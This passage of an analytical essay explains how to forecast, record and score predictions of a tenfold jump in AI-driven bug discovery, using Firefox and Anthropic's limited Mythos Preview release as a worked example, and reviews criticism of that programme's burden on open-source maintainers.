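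Developers' control over publication is harder to deal with. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues say that Lee and Brumley verified the results and transcripts, but only the transcripts for the public models are open to everyone else. A developer can also choose which partners get early access and which results to promote. The disappointing curl scan became public because the project's maintainer wrote about it. A government test might not help outsiders either, because the process that Axios said US agencies had to set up by 1 August is classified.

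A pilot agreement can reduce selective reporting by naming the participants and the measure in advance, setting a publication date and letting the partner publish even if the model produces no useful results. Developers can still choose not to start a pilot. If a developer announces ten pilots and publishes numbers from three, a forecaster should treat those three as a favourable sample and ask what happened in the other seven.

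## Putting a forecast together and scoring it

Good tests give a forecaster evidence, but a manager deciding how many engineers to keep free needs a probability. The forecaster can estimate one by stating the outcome, finding a base rate of jumps, splitting the expected growth into factors, giving each factor a range, combining the ranges and adjusting for other evidence. The forecaster can then record the forecast and later score it.

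The example below applies these steps to Firefox as of 6 March 2026, when Anthropic reported the 22 vulnerabilities, and uses only what was public that day. The inputs are illustrative. Anyone choosing them today already knows the result, so the example demonstrates the arithmetic but can't show what a forecaster would have said in March.

### State the outcome

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and concluded that a dated forecast needs an explicit target, comparable observations and a record of how each test was run. A suitable question in March would have been: "By 30 June 2026, will Mozilla or Anthropic report that one Claude model newer than Opus 4.6 found at least 220 security bugs that Mozilla has fixed in Firefox?" The unit is individual bugs, and the threshold is ten times the baseline of 22.

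A question about monthly fixes would depend less on the length of a single search. But Mozilla didn't publish its monthly counts until May, and its advisories grouped together the bugs Mozilla had found itself. The question above also allows the harness and the budget to change, so the forecast has to account for both changes.

### Find a base rate

A trend line gives an expected value but not the probability of a jump away from the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs. Past jumps offer a starting point for estimating that probability.

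In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps in progress. The researchers compared each new data point in a series with the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress had arrived at once. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced jumps that were both large and robust. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the 38 trends but made up only 1.4% of new data points. The 1.4% figure is more relevant here because a new model version resembles a new data point.

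Both rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. Studying only famous cases causes the same problem. If 5 of 100 software projects have a tenfold rise and people write about only those 5, a reader who collects the articles will find a jump in every project.

To avoid a sample biased toward jumps, the LessWrong essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. Its author judged that 12 had seen a big jump and expected about 4 of those, or 8% of the 50, to pass AI Impacts' stricter test. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study thought the rate for a single technology could be even lower, because some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies and a jump in any of them counts.

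In security too, the probability of a jump depends on how many projects the question covers. If each of 20 projects independently had a 1.4% chance of a jump, the chance of a jump in at least one would be 25%. Someone forecasting a jump in Firefox needs the rate for one project chosen in advance.

AI Impacts' criterion is also poorly suited to AI models. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on the cyber index would fall far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The result can also depend on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that was already accelerating.

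Recent model releases are a closer comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released at least eight prominent models in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. None brought a tenfold rise in Firefox fixes. Figures from Ben Asher and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, finding high-severity bugs during its two-week search about five times as fast as Mozilla had fixed them in 2025.

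That makes nine releases without a tenfold jump. A common formula for estimating a rate from few cases, Laplace's rule of succession, is

(jumps + 1) / (releases + 2) = 1/11, or about 9%.

With so little data, the result depends mostly on the formula's assumption that every rate was equally likely before any data came in. Even if the true rate were 28%, nine quiet releases in a row would occur about one time in twenty. The releases may also have been quiet because people had hardly used those models on Firefox. A reasonable base rate is therefore between 1% and 9%.

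### Split the growth into factors

The number of bugs found can grow because the model improves, because the harness improves or because someone pays for a larger search:

growth = model factor × harness factor × spending factor.

On 6 March there was a little public evidence for each factor. Opus 4.6 scored about 1.3 times as high as Opus 4.5 on CyberGym. Mozilla's researchers had begun their own experiments with Claude, and Anthropic said it planned to expand its security work significantly. Suppose the forecaster gives each factor a median of 1.5 and a 90% range of 1 to 2.25. The range is symmetric in ratios, because the median is 1.5 times the bottom and the top is 1.5 times the median.

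Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the forecaster can treat each logarithm as normally distributed and combine them as follows.

1. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the median, so each factor's standard deviation is 0.405 / 1.645 = 0.247.
2. The three medians add up to 1.216, and e^1.216 gives a median growth of about 3.4.
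3. For independent factors, the variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √3 × 0.247 = 0.427. The 90% range for total growth is 1.7 to 6.8.
4. The logarithm of 10 is 2.303. That is (2.303 − 1.216) / 0.427 = 2.54 standard deviations above the median, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%.

If all three factors reached the top of their ranges, growth would be 11.4-fold. But the chance of tenfold growth is tiny, because independent factors are seldom all high at once.

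If the forecaster doubles the standard deviations, each factor has a 90% range of 0.67 to 3.4. The median is still 3.4, but tenfold growth is only 1.27 standard deviations above it, and its probability rises to about 10%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the median growth and still give probabilities of a jump that differ twentyfold.

### Allow for factors that move together

The three factors probably weren't independent. A much better model attracts money, and it gives engineers a reason to build a better harness. Anthropic, for example, offered partners free credits because of what Mythos Preview could do. Positive correlation leaves the median unchanged but makes it more likely that all the factors are high, or all low, at once. If every pair has correlation ρ, the combined standard deviation is

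√(3 × (1 + 2ρ)) × the standard deviation of one factor.

| Correlation between each pair | Chance of tenfold growth, narrow ranges | Chance of tenfold growth, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 23% |

When the ranges are narrow, a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the chance by more than six. Factors can also offset each other. On a fixed budget, Mythos Preview's higher price per token would have reduced the amount of searching just as the model improved. A forecaster who can't estimate the correlation can at least calculate the result for several values and report how much it changes.

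### Adjust for other evidence

A forecaster who treats the factors as independent but can't choose between the narrow and wide ranges could give them equal weight, which makes the chance about 5%. This is within the base-rate range of 1% to 9%, so the two approaches don't conflict. If they had disagreed sharply, the forecaster would have needed to find out why before going on.

The next step is to consider evidence that neither approach has used, such as Anthropic's February warning about its saturated cyber tests. If such a warning is twice as likely before a jump as before an ordinary release, the odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 10%. Anthropic's plan to expand its security work shouldn't raise the probability again, because the spending factor already includes it.

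Several trend lines may also amount to little more than one piece of evidence. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single METR programme, so forecasts based on different subsets of those results could share the same error.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes why a jump is more probable when something improves quickly but doesn't affect the outcome being forecast until it passes a threshold. Early aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace argues that someone watching trends in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. In March 2026, exploit writing fitted this pattern because Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded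 at it. Finding bugs fitted less well because the model had already passed that threshold.

Forecasters can also adjust too little to new data. In February, the security association FIRST forecast 59,427 CVEs for 2026. By the end of April there had been 6,420 more than expected, an excess of 46%, as Salivio (2026) reports in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. The new forecast of 66,000 is almost exactly the February forecast plus those 6,420, which comes to 65,847. FIRST may have calculated it differently, but its figure matches an assumption of no further excess after April. Assuming a 46% excess for the whole year would have given about 87,000, which would still have been too low, since the count passed 109,000 by 5 December.

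### Record the forecast

A forecaster should write down the question, the probability, the full range, the reasons, the date and the source that will settle the question. The choice of source can decide a close question. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

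A forecast's range matters as much as its central figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the 90% range of FIRST's February forecast as 30,012 to 117,673. This range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the method used for Firefox applies. It implies a 12% chance that the 2026 total would be at least double the 2025 total. The total did at least double. A reader who saw only the median would have thought FIRST had missed that possibility.

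Company staff may be unable to publish a forecast about an unreleased model, but they could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, which is a short code computed from the text without revealing it. When they release the text later, anyone can check that it produces the same code. Carlini and colleagues did this in April for vulnerabilities they couldn't yet disclose.

### Score it

For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is perfect and higher scores are worse. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.33 from saying 10%, but 0.53 from saying 0.5% and 0.69 from saying 50%.

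For a full distribution, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines the score as −ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecast's probability curve at the observed value y. The table shows both versions of the score for the narrow and wide Firefox forecasts. It uses the count of 271 bugs, which settles the question above, and the rise in monthly fixes.

| Measure and type of score | Actual growth | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
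|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in headline search, tenfold or not | 12.3 | 5.30 | 2.30 |
| Monthly fixes, tenfold or not | 6.5 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Bugs in headline search, full distribution | 12.3 | 4.67 | 1.91 |
| Monthly fixes, full distribution | 6.5 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The wide forecast scores much better on the question as written. If monthly fixes had settled the yes-or-no question, the answer would have been no and the narrow forecast would have scored slightly better. The wide forecast scores better on the full distribution with either measure, though the narrow one would have scored better for any growth between 1.9 and 6.0.

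Anthropic's test on open-source code later suggested a model factor between 2.2 and 4. That is near or above the top of the narrow range for this factor, so the narrow forecast went wrong partly because it underestimated the model.

### Why one event says little about the forecaster

The wide forecast leads by 3 points on the question. If each forecaster keeps giving the same probabilities for later releases, the wide forecaster loses 0.1 points to the narrow one each time no jump occurs, so the lead is gone after about 30 releases without a jump. The wide forecaster does better in the long run only if jumps occur more often than about once in 31 releases, and we can't tell from one event how often they occur.

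Someone who gives every release a 90% chance of a jump would have scored 0.105 in March and beaten both. Lerch and colleagues simulated this problem by comparing a forecaster who used the available information perfectly with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every prediction. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

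A search for people who foresaw Mythos Preview will also find people who predict a jump for every model. Judging forecasts only on events that occurred gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, because false predictions of disaster go unpenalized. The practice persists even in meteorology, where *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent comparisons of weather models that use only cases in which an extreme event occurred.

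Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the bias. An evaluator would collect every release that someone gave about a 10% chance of a jump and check whether roughly one in ten brought one. This check needs many releases, because a forecaster whose 10% estimates are exactly right still has a 12% chance of seeing no jump in 20 releases.

### What a 10% chance should trigger

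Preparation is worthwhile if

probability of a jump × loss avoided > cost of preparing.

Suppose a software project can spend $100,000 to keep engineers free for a month, which would save $1.5 million if a flood of bug reports arrived. The project should spend the money if the chance of a flood is above 6.7%. That chance is 10% under the wide forecast and only 0.5% under the narrow one, so only the wide forecast justifies the expense, even though both have the same median growth.

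If each release has a 10% chance of a jump, nine in ten preparations are unnecessary. Over ten releases, the project would spend $1 million to avoid one loss of $1.5 million. If jumps actually occurred once in 30 releases, it would spend $3 million to avoid the same loss. Repeated false alarms also make staff less likely to respond to the next warning. The best early steps are therefore useful even without a jump. Mozilla's bug-finding pipeline was one such step, since it had already been useful with older models.

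A 10% chance is a good reason for a developer to prepare a staged release without yet committing to one. The developer can schedule a bug-discovery test for the first usable snapshot and arrange early access for the teams that maintain widely used software. Restricting the release is much more disruptive, because every other customer has to wait, including small projects that could have used the model to fix their own code. The developer can wait for the test results before deciding whether to do that.

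Spare capacity is most useful where fixes would otherwise pile up, including at organisations that install patches as well as projects that write them. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Its researchers found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches and attack systems that hadn't installed them. A faster flow of patches can therefore increase the danger for anyone slow to update.

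### The limited release of Mythos Preview

By April, Anthropic had measured a jump in the model's abilities, so it didn't need to forecast one. It limited the release because of a different forecast, that similar abilities would spread before long, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. Carlini and colleagues thought that attackers might benefit most in the short term and defenders in the long term. If so, giving defenders early access was worth making other customers wait.

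The prediction that such abilities would spread came true quickly. The partners' head start in finding flaws lasted between three and four months, until Anthropic released Opus 5 to all its customers in July. Mozilla used the time well, but most open-source projects could not have, since at the time of the announcement maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found.

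Critics think the programme achieved little and burdened the people it was meant to help. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and reports that attackers had exploited only two of them. Anthropic's records listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic's scanner leaves the checking to maintainers, and notes that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

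Some of these figures understate the programme's results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public records cover only what Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products. CVE counts also miss most of the Firefox bugs because Mozilla groups multiple bugs under a single CVE.

Most of the 37,966 findings were unreviewed candidates. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). It is fairer to compare the number of patches with the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to 680 projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that 629 of Anthropic's findings had confirmed patches by the end of November,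 which is about 12% of those disclosed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened after an immediate general release, so the small number of exploited flaws doesn't show whether the caution was justified. Attackers might have exploited few of these flaws anyway, or the head start might have prevented attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similarly low share for AI-discovered vulnerabilities in general.

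The critics are right about the capacity to fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as it donated to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as to search for flaws, and large companies had their own engineers. But volunteer maintainers still had to review what arrived, so a forecast of ten times as many discoveries implied ten times as much work for them. They may soon have less time to do it, because Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, down from the limit of up to 135 days it set in April for publishing details.
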